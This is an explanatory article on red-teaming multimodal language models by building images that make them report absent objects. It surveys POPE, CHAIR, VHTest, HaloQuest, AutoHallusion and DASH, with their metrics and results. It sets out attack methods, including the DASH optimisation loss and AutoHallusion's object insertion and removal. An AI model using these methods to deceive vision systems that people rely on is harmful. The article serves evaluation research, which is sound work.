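# Generating images that make multimodal language models hallucinate, as a red-teaming method

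## What the method tests and what it needs

A multimodal language model (also called an MLLM, LVLM or VLM) takes images as well as text and answers in text. Sometimes it states something that the image contradicts or does not support, which researchers call a hallucination. One way to study hallucinations is to generate images that cause them. Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, started from a photograph of a banana on a plate, with no knife in it. Several multimodal models correctly answered "No" when asked whether there was a knife. The researchers then generated a slightly altered version in which the banana's stem resembles the edge of a blade. A person still sees no knife in the new image, but the same models all answered "Yes".

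In this example, the knife is the target object, meaning the absent object that the researchers want the model to report. The tested model is the one they make the image for. A pair of pictures like this is more useful than a single mistake because the pictures differ in little besides the stem, so researchers can investigate what in that difference changed the answer.

### How a model arrives at "Yes"

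Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe the usual build: a vision encoder, a language model, and a network that aligns the two. The vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, often called visual tokens. The language model receives these together with the words of the question and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. For the question "Do you see a knife in the image?" the quantity of interest is

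p("Yes" | question, visual tokens)

Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 0.7 and "Yes" 0.25. It will normally print "No". An altered image that raises "Yes" to 0.6 changes the answer to "Yes". The model need not search the plate for a knife as a separate step, because it answers by predicting text from both the image and what the language model learned in training.

The probability also carries more information than the printed answer. A rise from 0.25 to 0.35 leaves the answer at "No" but shows that a change to the image helped. Someone with white-box access (access to the model's weights) can compute a gradient, which gives the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. Someone with black-box access can only send images and read the replies.

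### Which errors count, and what red-teaming means here

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniHallu*, count an output as hallucinated if it contains any claim that the input contradicts or fails to support. They sort such claims into errors about objects, attributes, relations and events. In the banana picture, reporting a knife is an object error, calling the yellow banana green is an attribute error, and saying it is under the plate is a relation error. Event errors concern actions and their order, so they matter more in video than in a single photograph. Systems that generate images have mostly targeted objects, because a separate program can check whether a picture contains a knife much more easily than whether a boat is "near" the shore.

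A model asked whether an image contains an object can wrongly answer "Yes" or "No". Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, call a wrong "Yes" a false-positive hallucination. They concentrate on this error because existing detection benchmarks, full of photographs with labelled objects, can already expose missed objects. Any evaluation still has to report both errors, because a model that always answers "No" would have no false-positive hallucinations but would be useless.

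This work is red-teaming in a slightly broader sense than usual. In their survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), Lin, Mu and colleagues describe red-teaming as a controlled process, typically run by a model's developers, that probes the model to uncover harmful behaviour. Much of it consists of jailbreaks, which aim to produce output that breaks safety guidelines. The survey separates jailbreaks from adversarial attacks, which aim to produce wrong output. The search for hallucinations belongs with adversarial attacks.

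The difference matters most in grading. A grader can recognise instructions for building a weapon from the text alone, but "There is a knife on the plate" is a harmless sentence that has to be checked against the image. Red-teaming for hallucinations therefore always needs a source of truth about the image that is independent of the tested model. Any harm comes later, when a person or system acts on the false sentence. Li and colleagues give the example of a driving system that misreads its surroundings. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) points to visually impaired people who rely on automatic captions, many of whom prefer a correct caption to a complete one.

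### POPE and CHAIR

Two measures of object hallucination are common in the literature. One is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a set of yes/no questions that Li and colleagues introduced. They took 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection annotated for 80 kinds of object, and asked six questions about each, in the form "Is there a chair in the image?" The named object is present for half of the questions and absent for the rest.

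They chose the absent objects in three ways. Random sampling takes any absent object. Popular sampling takes the absent objects most frequent in the whole collection. Adversarial sampling takes those that most often appear with objects in the photograph, such as a computer mouse when the photograph shows a laptop. They chose this design because they had seen that roughly half of the objects models invented in captions were among the ten most frequent in MSCOCO. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a larger version that adds two image collections, for a total of 27,000 questions.

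Accuracy depends heavily on which absent objects the questions name. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, answered 88.7% of the questions correctly under random sampling, 81.4% under popular sampling and 74.4% under adversarial sampling. Its recall, the share of present objects to which it answered "Yes", stayed between 93% and 94% under all three. The questions cover equal numbers of present and absent objects, so accuracy is the average of recall and the true negative rate, which is the share of absent objects to which the model answered "No". Under adversarial sampling the true negative rate was therefore 2 × 74.37 − 93.33 = 55.4%, which means the model wrongly answered "Yes" for 44.6% of the absent objects. Under random sampling, the same calculation gives an error rate of 16.5%. These models date from 2023 and the absolute numbers are out of date,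 but the reason to search is that the error rate depends on which absent object the question names.

POPE's main score is F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of "Yes" answers that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 can make a bad model look better than it is. MultiModal-GPT answered "Yes" to every question under popular and adversarial sampling, so its answers did not depend on the picture, yet it had a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. Li and colleagues report the share of "Yes" answers next to F1, and that share is best read first.

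CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) is the older measure, from Rohrbach and colleagues, and works on free descriptions. A program goes through a caption, picks out every word that stands for one of the 80 MSCOCO objects (it maps "player" to "person", and takes care that a "hot dog" does not count as a dog), and compares the result with the objects that human annotations and human captions place in the image. There are two versions:

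CHAIR per mention = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR per caption = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

One of their examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a photograph without a bench. It mentions three objects and invents one, so the score is 0.33 per mention and 1.00 per caption. Over several captions, the per-caption score also depends on how the invented objects are distributed. Suppose a model describes four photographs and mentions 3, 5, 2 and 2 objects, for a total of 12. It invents one object in the 3-object caption and two in the 5-object caption. CHAIR is then 3/12 = 25% per mention and 2/4 = 50% per caption. If all three invented objects were in the 5-object caption, the per-mention score would stay at 25%, but the per-caption score would drop to 1/4 = 25%. Neither version counts an omitted object,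 or an invented object outside the 80 categories, as an error.

This makes CHAIR sensitive to how much a model writes. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a short caption", its per-caption score was 32.7%. When they asked for "a brief description", the captions grew by about 40% and the score rose to 62.7%. InstructBLIP, whose captions were only about eight words long, scored under 4% with both prompts. A CHAIR score therefore means little without the prompt and the length limit. *Not Blind but Silenced*, a May 2026 paper that still relies on CHAIR, reports a prompt asking for a detailed description and a limit of 512 tokens.

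Li and colleagues present POPE as more stable than CHAIR. Across four wordings of the request, LLaVA's F1 on POPE averaged 67.4 with a standard deviation of 0.78 points, while its CHAIR score per mention averaged 13.9 with a standard deviation of 3.22. This comparison is weaker than it looks because LLaVA answered "Yes" to more than 95% of POPE's questions, and a model that always answers "Yes" gets an F1 of 66.7 whatever the wording. A model with more balanced answers would have been a better test.

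A model may wrongly say "Yes" when asked whether an image contains a knife, yet never mention a knife when describing the image unprompted. Li and colleagues compared direct answers with captions for two models. InstructBLIP answered "No" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 answered "No" for 1,445 and mentioned 5. Nearly all the objects that did appear in captions had received a "Yes". A "No" is therefore a good sign that the model will leave the object out of its description, but these figures don't test whether a "Yes" means the model will mention it. Most of the systems for generating images rely on direct questions, so the hallucinations they find may not occur in unprompted descriptions.

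### What a fixed test set can show

POPE is a static benchmark, a fixed set of images and questions that is the same for every model. Its great strength is that scores can be compared directly. If one model scores 81% and another 68%, the difference comes from the models, not from the difficulty of the questions. Researchers can also repeat the test years later, or before and after a change in training. As of September 2026, papers such as *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still use POPE for this purpose.

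A test like POPE would miss the failure with the banana. Adversarial sampling would tend to choose an object like a knife for a photograph of food on a plate. The models would answer "No" and pass, and the benchmark would not reveal that a small change to the stem was enough to make them fail. POPE picks objects by how often they occur in the collection, regardless of any model's answers, so it finds a weakness specific to one model only by luck. It is also limited to scenes that have already been photographed and labelled, and to questions about 80 kinds of object.

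Static benchmarks also become outdated. Augustin and colleagues measured true negative rates of 95% to 97% on POPE for three newer models. Rates this high leave little room to tell good models apart, especially since some of the labels are wrong, as *RePOPE* (2025) documents. They could mean that hallucination is nearly solved or, equally, that these particular questions have become easy, and the scores alone can't show which.

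Generated images can reveal a model's failures because the search targets them. This makes results harder to compare across models, since images made for one model are not a neutral test of another, and the success rate depends on the skill of the search as much as on the weakness of the model. The success rate also doesn't measure how often the model errs in ordinary use. For example, finding a misleading version of three photographs in ten doesn't show that the model is wrong about three in ten ordinary photographs.

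### The tools for making and checking images

Many of these searches use CLIP, a pair of networks that *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced. One network turns an image into a vector and the other does the same for a text. Training on matching pairs pulls the vector of a picture towards that of its caption and away from those of other captions. The result, a CLIP embedding, makes it possible to compare pictures with pictures and pictures with words. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

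cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25 = 0.96. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions. A search can use this similarity to retrieve photographs that resemble a given one, to keep an altered image close to its original, or to push an image away from the text "a photo of a knife". An image with low similarity to that text may still contain a knife, because the embedding summarizes the whole image and a small object at the edge may hardly change it.

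The images themselves mostly come from diffusion models. In training, a program adds noise to images step by step, and a network learns to undo each step. To generate a picture, the model starts from noise and removes it gradually, with a text or an embedding as a guide. Many such models work on a compressed form of the image, z₀. Yazdan Parast and colleagues give the standard rule for the noised version, which amounts to

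z = √a · z₀ + √(1 − a) · noise

where a falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise builds up. At a = 0.64 the mixture is 0.8 parts image and 0.6 parts noise. A model that begins its denoising from such a half-noised photograph, and not from pure noise, tends to keep the layout of the scene while the details shift. This is how one gets a second banana on much the same plate.

An object detector then has to check whether the generated image contains the target object. The detector is a separate vision model that marks objects in an image and gives each a confidence score. Open-vocabulary detectors are suitable because they accept the name of any object, and the target may be a knife in one search and a suitcase in the next. The user has to set the confidence score at which an image is rejected. A low threshold lets through few images that contain the object, but it also rejects many good images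 that don't. Raising it keeps more images of both kinds.

### Three conditions for a useful image

An image counts as evidence of hallucination only if the model reports the target object, the object is absent from the image, and the image is natural enough for the error to matter.

If the model already answered "Yes" when asked about the object in the original photograph, a "Yes" to the altered version doesn't show that the alteration had any effect. With a model like MultiModal-GPT, which says "Yes" to everything, any picture would pass. The wording of the question can also matter. Augustin and colleagues found that one of their models answered "Yes" to their images much less often when the question was worded more like those used in its training.

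Ensuring that the object is absent from the image is harder, because the search can add it. The most direct way to make a model report a knife is to draw one, and nothing prevents an optimiser that only raises the probability of "Yes" from doing so. The model would then be right, and the researchers would be wrong to call its answer a hallucination. Other cases are ambiguous. If the banana's stem is made to look a little more like a blade, some people will say that there is a knife on the plate, and "Yes" becomes a defensible answer rather than a clear error.

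A generated image can be unnatural in two ways. It may be so smeared that nobody could say with confidence what it shows, which makes it unrealistic and also makes it hard to judge whether an object is absent. Or it may look ordinary but contain a calculated pattern of tiny pixel changes that a camera would be very unlikely to produce. Augustin and colleagues note that optimising pixels directly typically leads to adversarial samples of this second kind. The resulting error is a real concern if somebody sets out to attack the model, but it is only weak evidence of how the model handles everyday photographs.

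The conditions are hard to meet together. Stronger cues for a knife make the model more likely to answer "Yes", but they also make the image more likely to contain something that could fairly be called a knife. Staying close to the original photograph helps keep the image natural and free of knives, but leaves less room to change the answer.

Researchers usually summarize results with the success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce an image judged free of the target object but in which the model still reports it. This rate doesn't measure how natural the images look, which requires a separate measurement, such as human ratings. The rate also depends on the denominator. For example, the tested model might already get 200 of 1,000 photographs without a knife wrong. If the search then produces a misleading image from 200 of the remaining 800, the success rate is 25% of the photographs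 tried but 20% of those collected. Researchers often also show the successful images to a different model, called the receiving model. If 120 of the 200 mislead that model too, the transfer rate is 60%, calculated from the 200 successes rather than the 800 attempts.

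## Images made from written prompts or by editing: VHTest, HaloQuest and AutoHallusion

This method began in 2024 with three systems, each based on an idea about what causes models to make errors. VHTest builds on mistakes a model has already made, and AutoHallusion on which objects a model associates with each other. HaloQuest relies mostly on the wording of the question. Developers have since replaced the models that the three groups tested, so the error rates below describe early multimodal models and are less useful now than the methods for building the images.

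### From known mistakes to new pictures

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built VHTest to get away from existing photographs, which models may have seen in training. They still needed photographs to begin with. Many multimodal models use CLIP as their vision encoder, so if CLIP gives two different scenes nearly the same vector, the language model may have no way to tell them apart. To find such scenes, they compared CLIP with DINO v2, a vision encoder trained without captions, and kept pairs of MSCOCO photographs with

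CLIP similarity ≥ 0.9 and DINO v2 similarity ≤ 0.55

VHTest selected the 200 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity and tested GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, on 800 questions written about them, 100 for each of eight failure types. GPT-4V answered 204 of the questions incorrectly.

In the second step, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4V the picture, the question, its own wrong answer and a note of the error, and asked it to explain the likely cause and how to produce more such images. They collected ten explanations for each failure type and had the model condense them into one paragraph. The paragraph on counting mentions objects that are packed closely, overlap or are only partly visible, and the one on orientation mentions busy backgrounds and neighbouring objects that face other ways. These explanations are the model's guesses about its own errors. The researchers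 tested only how hard the resulting pictures are, not whether any particular guess is right.

Some types had fewer than ten failures to explain. GPT-4V answered every shape question correctly and missed only two questions about size and eight about colour. Huang and colleagues made up wrong answers to fill the gap and asked GPT-4V to explain those. As a result, 20 of the 80 explanations, including all ten for shape, are about mistakes that no model had made.

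In the third step, the image generator DALL-E 3 received the paragraph within a longer instruction to draw a picture that would make multimodal models answer wrongly. DALL-E 3 expands prompts itself before drawing. Other generators produced poor pictures from the paragraph alone, so GPT-4 wrote their prompts. A person then examined each picture, filled in a question template such as "Describe the shape of the [object] in the picture", and wrote the correct answer. The person discarded the picture if no question had a clear answer. Huang and colleagues give no other reason for discarding pictures, so the low scores below don't come from keeping only the pictures that models got wrong.

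The result was 150 pictures with questions for each failure type, or 1,200 pictures in total. Every question has an open and a yes/no version. Making the set took about 300 hours of human work, or 15 minutes per picture. The table shows accuracy on the open questions next to GPT-4V's accuracy on the original photographs.

| Failure type | What the model gets wrong | GPT-4V, photographs | GPT-4V, VHTest | LLaVA-1.5, VHTest | MiniGPT-v2, VHTest |
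|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | which objects are there | 88.0% | 42.7% | 24.0% | 1.3% |
| Shape | an object's shape | 100.0% | 48.7% | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Colour | an object's colour | 92.0% | 46.0% | 26.7% | 5.3% |
| Orientation | the direction an object faces | 28.0% | 15.3% | 14.0% | 12.7% |
| Text | letters and words in the picture | 60.0% | 36.7% | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Size | which object is larger | 98.0% | 41.3% | 35.3% | 14.0% |
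| Position | where objects are relative to each other | 70.0% | 54.7% | 34.7% | 14.7% |
| Counting | how many objects there are | 60.0% | 21.3% | 19.3% | 2.7% |
| Average | | 74.5% | 38.3% | 22.9% | 7.5% |

GPT-4V's average accuracy fell by almost half. The questions changed along with the pictures, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the pictures alone, but a fall from 100% to 48.7% on shape is hard to attribute to wording. That result also fits poorly with the idea behind the second step, because the description for shape was based entirely on invented mistakes.

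VHTest counts any factually wrong answer as a hallucination, including an overlooked object or a miscount. This definition covers errors that are quite different from inventing things, as the orientation questions show. Two of the three orientation templates offer eight directions, so blind guessing would score at least 12.5%, and none of the three models did much better. They may have been unable to tell which way the object faced.

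Scores on the yes/no version are higher but less informative, because guessing alone gives 50%. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on it, and all scored between 51.3% and 61.1%. GPT-4V scored highest, and a model that knew 22% of the answers and guessed the rest would get the same score.

Huang and colleagues also compared four image generators on 30 counting pictures each. The three models' average accuracy was 14.4% with DALL-E 3, 15.6% with Midjourney 6, 22.1% with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 25.6% with Stable Diffusion XL. They call DALL-E 3 the most effective, but its lead over Midjourney is one answer in 90.

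### Unusual pictures and misleading questions

VHTest's open questions about absent objects falsely imply that the objects are present. The human workers asked GPT-4V for objects that are missing from the scene but would be expected there or resemble something in it. A template then asks the tested model to describe one of these objects. *HaloQuest*, by Wang, Bingham and colleagues, uses this kind of question as one of its three triggers for hallucination.

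A false-premise question assumes something that the image contradicts. One example asks whether a man's earrings are gold or silver, although he wears none. A question with insufficient context can't be answered from the image, such as one asking for the name of a city that nothing in the picture identifies. The third trigger is visual difficulty. The picture contains the answer, but finding it requires attention to detail, for example to tell whether a man is sitting on a stool or a chair.

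Wang and colleagues built HaloQuest from existing images rather than generating new ones to mislead a model. Of its 7,748 entries, 3,202 use real photographs drawn at random from Open Images, a public collection. The other 4,546 use pictures that people had made with Midjourney or Stable Diffusion and posted in online galleries. The team searched these galleries for combinations of a subject and an attribute, such as animals and emotion, and favoured pictures with many views and good ratings. Human annotators kept those that were unusual, such as a golden retriever wearing newspaper pages as a cape, but still understandable, since a model's wrong answer reveals little about the model if people can't make sense of the picture.

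For each image, crowdworkers wrote one question that nobody could answer by looking at it and one about a subtle detail with a clear answer. The unanswerable questions later became the false-premise and insufficient-context groups. To produce more questions, a system combining GPT-4 with a smaller vision model wrote a long caption that contained errors. Language models split the caption into single statements, such as that the dog has newspaper on its back, and people marked each one true or false. A language model then turned the marked statements into questions with answers. The caption's errors were useful because a statement marked false could serve as the false premise of a question.

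Several multimodal models then answered the draft questions. Annotators dropped or rewrote questions that were too easy and flagged ambiguous answers. HaloQuest is therefore difficult partly because its questions were selected for difficulty, which was not the case for VHTest. Most of the entries are for training. The remaining 608 are for evaluation: 304 have false premises, 183 are visually difficult and 121 have insufficient context.

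The thirteen open models scored between 6.9% and 35.9% on these, according to human raters. The best of them, BEiT-3, was the smallest, with 0.7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues ran the three commercial models only on images without people, so the scores in the last three rows below are not strictly comparable with those in the first two.

| Model | All questions | False premise | Visually difficult | Insufficient context |
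|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (13B) | 10.9% | 2.3% | 30.6% | 2.5% |
| InstructBLIP (12B) | 25.5% | 28.4% | 33.3% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4 | 62.9% | 64.7% | 46.9% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 68.5% | 58.3% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.1% | 80.4% | 57.3% | 91.0% |

LLaVA almost never rejected a question. For example, it would name a colour for a flag that wasn't in the image. It did best on questions that could be answered from the image. The commercial models, by contrast, were good at declining to answer and weakest at recognising what the image showed.

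HaloQuest's overall score is a poor guide to how well a model reads images. In 425 of the 608 evaluation questions (70%), the right response is that the picture doesn't show what the question assumes or asks for, so a model that always gave this response could score close to 70% without using the image. That response doesn't work on the visually difficult questions, where GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about the same, although their overall scores differ by eight points.

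Wang and colleagues also tested whether generated pictures measure a model's ability as well as real photographs do. Most models scored somewhat higher on the generated pictures. BEiT-3 scored 41.2% on generated pictures and 26.3% on real ones, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower on generated pictures, with 74.7% against 78.7%. Across models, the two scores correlate at 0.97. The wide gap between open and commercial models raises this figure, but the correlation is still about 0.92 among the thirteen open models alone. Models therefore rank in much the same order on generated pictures as on photographs, at least when people choose intelligible pictures and write the questions in the same way for both.

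To grade free-form answers, Wang and colleagues had a Gemini model extract the main point of the answer and of the reference, then decide whether the two agreed. Its grades matched those of human raters 95.3% of the time, compared with 93.4% for a simple text prompt. But it scored GPT-4o at 63.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 77.9%, while human raters scored them at 68.1% and 76.1%. The gap between the two models was therefore almost 15 points with the automatic grader, compared with 8 with human raters.

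### Finding what a model expects, and breaking it

*AutoHallusion* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) again changes the image. The researchers suspect that a multimodal model often answers from what its language model has learned about typical scenes. A desk with a monitor usually has a keyboard, so the model may report a keyboard that isn't there. If they are right, one can find the model's weak points with text alone and then build the image.

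The procedure begins with a scene. The tested model expands a short name, such as "modern kitchen interior", into a list of fitting objects, and DALL-E 3 draws it. Alternatively, the scene can be a COCO photograph (COCO is another name for MSCOCO). An object detector checks which objects are really in the picture. Then comes the probing: Wu and colleagues describe these objects in words, without the image, and find out how strongly the model expects some further object. They look for the two extremes,

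P(object | rest of the scene) ≤ δ, for an object that seems out of place

P(object | rest of the scene) ≥ 1 − δ, for an object that seems certain to be there

where δ is a small number. The description must not mention the object itself, because the model would then repeat what it had just read.

There are three ways to make an image that exploits a model's expectations. The first inserts an object that doesn't fit the scene, such as a cooking pot in an office, in the hope that the model will overlook it. The second inserts one of two objects that usually occur together, such as a coffee maker and coffee beans, and asks about the other. The third removes an object that the rest of the scene strongly suggests.

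The choice of object depends on a distance between what the language model expects and what is true. The distance runs from 0 (fully expected) to 1. Suppose a kitchen contains an island, a pendant lamp and a clock. Bar stools might be at 0.1 from the island and 0.4 from each of the others, for a sum of 0.9. A light bulb might be at 0.05 from the lamp and 0.8 from each of the others, for a sum of 1.65. An octopus might be at 0.9 from all three, for a sum of 2.7. The octopus has the largest sum, so it is the odd object to insert, and the stools have the smallest, so they are the expected object to remove. For a pair, only the smallest single distance matters, so the bulb is chosen because it is only 0.05 from the lamp.

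The editing is crude. Wu and colleagues cut an object out of its own picture and paste it into the scene, typically at 200 × 200 pixels in a 1024 × 1024 image, or just under 4% of the area. They did this rather than have an image generator paint the object in, to make sure that the insertion succeeded and introduced no artifacts. To remove an object, they had DALL-E 2 paint over it.

Only the second and third strategies can produce a false-positive hallucination. If a sheep is pasted into an office and the model answers that there is no sheep, the model has missed an object. Wu and colleagues count this as a hallucination too because, in their view, the answer came from the language model's learned associations rather than from the image.

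One AutoHallusion scene shows a city bus at night, with a street lamp, a tree and a bus shelter. AutoHallusion inserted a running person, and because the probing had paired "person" with "smartphone", the smartphone became the target object. The versions of the question give the model increasing amounts of text. The plain version asks whether there is a smartphone in the image. A second version first states that there is a person in the image, and a third first gives the model's own caption. GPT-4V answered the plain question correctly, but when the question mentioned the person, it answered that the person seemed to be holding a smartphone while running. LLaVA-1.6 said "No" to both. Other scenes also have questions about position, such as whether an inserted stop sign is to the right of a mirror.

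### Judging answers by the edit and by each other

Editing is attractive because the correct answer is known without any labelling. Someone who pastes a sheep into a picture of an office knows that the sheep is there and where it is. GPT-4V-Turbo, one of the tested models, compared each answer with the correct one.

Inserting an object is good evidence that the image contains it. Removing an object is weaker evidence that it is absent, because another of the same type may remain. In one café scene, the program removed a glass, but the detector had missed a second one, and GPT-4V was marked wrong for seeing it. When a question is about the absent object in a pair, its absence is less certain still, because no edit removed it. For example, there is no smartphone by the bus only if the original scene and the pasted runner both lack one.

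Even inserting an object can produce a flawed test. Wu and colleagues pasted a refrigerator onto a horse in a hiking scene, but it was so hard to recognize that they list the image as a failure of their method. GPT-4V described large wooden boxes. In another scene, GPT-4V answered that a microwave was not part of the original picture and looked like an edited addition. The grader counted this as wrong, although the model had clearly detected the microwave.

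A second test can be used in such cases because it doesn't require knowing what the image shows. If a model answers "No" when asked about the smartphone and then "Yes" when the question also mentions a person, one of the two answers must be wrong. Wu and colleagues look for conflicts between answers to differently worded questions, and between an answer and the model's own caption. However, a model that is wrong every time passes this test, and the added text can itself be misleading. In a kitchen scene from which they had removed the bar stools, LLaVA-1.6 first answered correctly that there were none. The next question opened with a description of the kitchen that included "white stools", and the model changed its answer to "Yes", so the contradiction may have come from the false description.

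Wu and colleagues checked the successful cases by hand and found that the grading was correct for 92.6% of the questions and answers.

### What the success rates count

AutoHallusion reports average success rates of 97.7% on generated scenes and 98.7% on COCO photographs, across three strategies and five models. The table below breaks these averages down. Wu and colleagues give the denominators as 200 generated cases per experiment and 126 COCO scenes, though values such as 97.4% can't come from exactly 200 cases. The last column counts only cases where an answer about an object's existence disagreed with the edit.

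| Strategy | Model | Any error, generated scenes | Any error, COCO scenes | Wrong about existence, generated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an unexpected object | GPT-4V-Turbo | 96.0% | 100.0% | 62.0% |
| | Gemini Pro Vision | 97.0% | 100.0% | 75.5% |
| | Claude 3 | 97.4% | 100.0% | 81.5% |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | 97.7% | 100.0% | 87.4% |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 98.1% | 100.0% | 89.8% |
| Insert one of a pair | GPT-4V-Turbo | 99.5% | 100.0% | 60.5% |
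| | Gemini Pro Vision | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| | Claude 3 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 86.0% |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Remove an expected object | GPT-4V-Turbo | 93.0% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| | Gemini Pro Vision | 95.0% | 96.8% | 77.0% |
| | Claude 3 | 99.0% | 98.4% | 92.0% |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | 97.1% | 93.1% | 71.4% |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 96.7% | 97.8% | 72.7% |

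Rates this close to 100% may overstate how often models answer wrongly, because they count cases, and each case offers several chances to fail: on existence, on position, and by contradiction. A model that independently got 40% of questions wrong would fail at least once in six questions 95% of the time. Wu and colleagues later assembled a benchmark from their cases and scored it question by question. GPT-4V-Turbo answered 66.0% correctly, and Claude 3, the weakest model, 37.1%. Both scores are poor, but neither model failed on nearly every question.

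A control experiment shows the same thing more clearly. Wu and colleagues repeated the insertion for GPT-4V-Turbo with objects that fit the scene. The rate for any error fell only from 96.0% to 93.0%, so nearly all of it is unrelated to broken expectations. The rate for existence errors alone fell from 62.0% to 27.5%, with randomly chosen objects in between at 50.5%. This drop, visible only in the narrower rate, is the paper's best evidence that expectations matter.

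GPT-4V-Turbo also made more errors when the unexpected objects were smaller. It was wrong about existence in 78.5% of cases with objects of 100 × 100 pixels, and in 43.5% with objects of 400 × 400 pixels. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors on small objects to the vision encoder, and chose 200 pixels as a compromise. Some of the 62.0% error rate at that size probably still comes from errors by the vision encoder.

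The rows for removals are the most informative about false-positive hallucinations. Apart from cases like the second glass, a model that answered an existence question wrongly in those rows reported an object that the edit had removed. The rows for pairs are harder to interpret because they combine questions about the inserted object with questions about its absent partner, so they don't show how often a model reported a smartphone that wasn't there.

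### How much the tested model shapes the images

Yazdan Parast and colleagues object that generating images from carefully designed prompts uses no feedback from the tested model, and so can't find weaknesses specific to it. They give as examples AutoHallusion and ImageNet-D, another set of generated images.

In AutoHallusion, Wu and colleagues ask the tested model which objects it expects. To check whether this matters, they also showed all models the images built with GPT-4V-Turbo. When one object of a pair was inserted, Gemini Pro Vision's error rate on existence questions fell from 99.5% with its own images to 67.0% with GPT-4V-Turbo's, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 98.4% to 64.1%. Claude 3's rose slightly, from 86.0% to 89.0%. When objects were removed, no model's rate changed by more than five points. The scenes changed along with the objects, so the comparison can't separate their effects,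 but for pairs at least, much of the difference seems to depend on which model's expectations were used to build the image.

VHTest uses coarser feedback, in that GPT-4V's failures shape one description per failure type, and every picture of that type is generated from that description. Huang and colleagues compared a counting description based on three real failures with one based on three invented ones, generating ten pictures from each. GPT-4V's accuracy was 30% on the first set and 70% on the second. Real failures seem to help, although with ten pictures per set, a single answer changes accuracy by ten points. LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 also scored lower on the first set (20% versus 50%, and 10% versus 30%), even though the failures were GPT-4V's. The description based on real failures therefore seems to make counting hard in general more than it targets a weakness specific to one model.

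The objection applies fully to HaloQuest's images. People unconnected with the project made them for other purposes, and annotators chose them because they were unusual. Models affected only which questions were kept.

None of the three methods makes a second attempt at the same image. If pasting in a runner makes the model more likely to answer "Yes" when asked about the smartphone, but the printed answer stays "No", the case counts as a failure and the method doesn't build on the progress. But these methods need only black-box access, so Wu and colleagues could include GPT-4V-Turbo, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 among the models they tested.

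## Using generated images to search real photographs: DASH

DASH (Detection and Assessment of Systematic Hallucinations), published by Augustin and colleagues in 2025, looks for groups of similar real photographs on which a model makes the same false-positive error, such as reporting a leopard in photographs of beads. Unlike the three earlier systems, it improves its generated images step by step. It then uses them as search queries to find the real photographs, rather than as test images.

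A single wrong "Yes" could come from an odd angle or bad lighting. But if the model reports a leopard in dozens of different pictures of beads, the beads probably contribute to the error, and someone photographing a necklace could get the same result. Augustin and colleagues call such errors systematic.

DASH searches ReLAION-5B, a public collection of links to several billion images on the web. An index stores a CLIP embedding of each image and returns the images whose embeddings are most similar to that of a query, which can be text or an image. Running a multimodal model on billions of images for hundreds of objects would be impractical, so the method depends on queries that retrieve images likely to make the model hallucinate.

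### Text queries and optimised images

DASH-LLM, the simpler of the two searches, uses text. Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B writes 50 short image descriptions for each target object. It must describe things that often appear with the object, without mentioning the object or its parts. For a fire engine, "a fire station with bright red doors" is acceptable, but "a red truck with emergency equipment" is not. The first list sometimes names the object anyway or contains repeats, so a second prompt has Llama check and correct it.

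These descriptions are guesses about what usually accompanies an object. AutoHallusion collects similar guesses from the tested model, but these come from Llama, and every tested model gets the same 50 queries for a given object. Llama's list for a hockey puck includes frozen ponds, but it is unlikely to include triggers that have no obvious connection to the object.

DASH-OPT starts from the same descriptions and adapts them to the tested model. An image generator, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one denoising step, draws a picture from each description. An optimiser then changes the picture to lower this loss:

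loss = −log p("Yes" | question, image) − log(1 − d)

Here d is the object detector's confidence that the target object is in the image. If the detector marks several regions, d is the highest confidence among them. Values below 0.05 count as zero. Some models begin an answer with "yes" and others with "Yes", so Augustin and colleagues chose the token to optimise separately for each model.

The first term pushes the image towards causing a hallucination. If it were removed, any image without the object would minimise the loss. Drawing the object would otherwise be the easiest way to lower the loss, so the second term penalises it. Suppose one image shows an actual leopard, with p("Yes") = 0.99 and d = 0.9. With natural logarithms, its loss is 0.01 + 2.30 = 2.31. An image that shows only beads, with p("Yes") = 0.79 and d = 0, has a loss of 0.24, so the optimisation favours it.

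The penalty is small when the detector's confidence is low. At d = 0.1 it is just 0.11, so an optimised picture could still contain a hint of the object. This matters less than it otherwise would, because DASH never counts the optimised picture as a hallucination. It counts only photographs it retrieves, and each must pass its own check.

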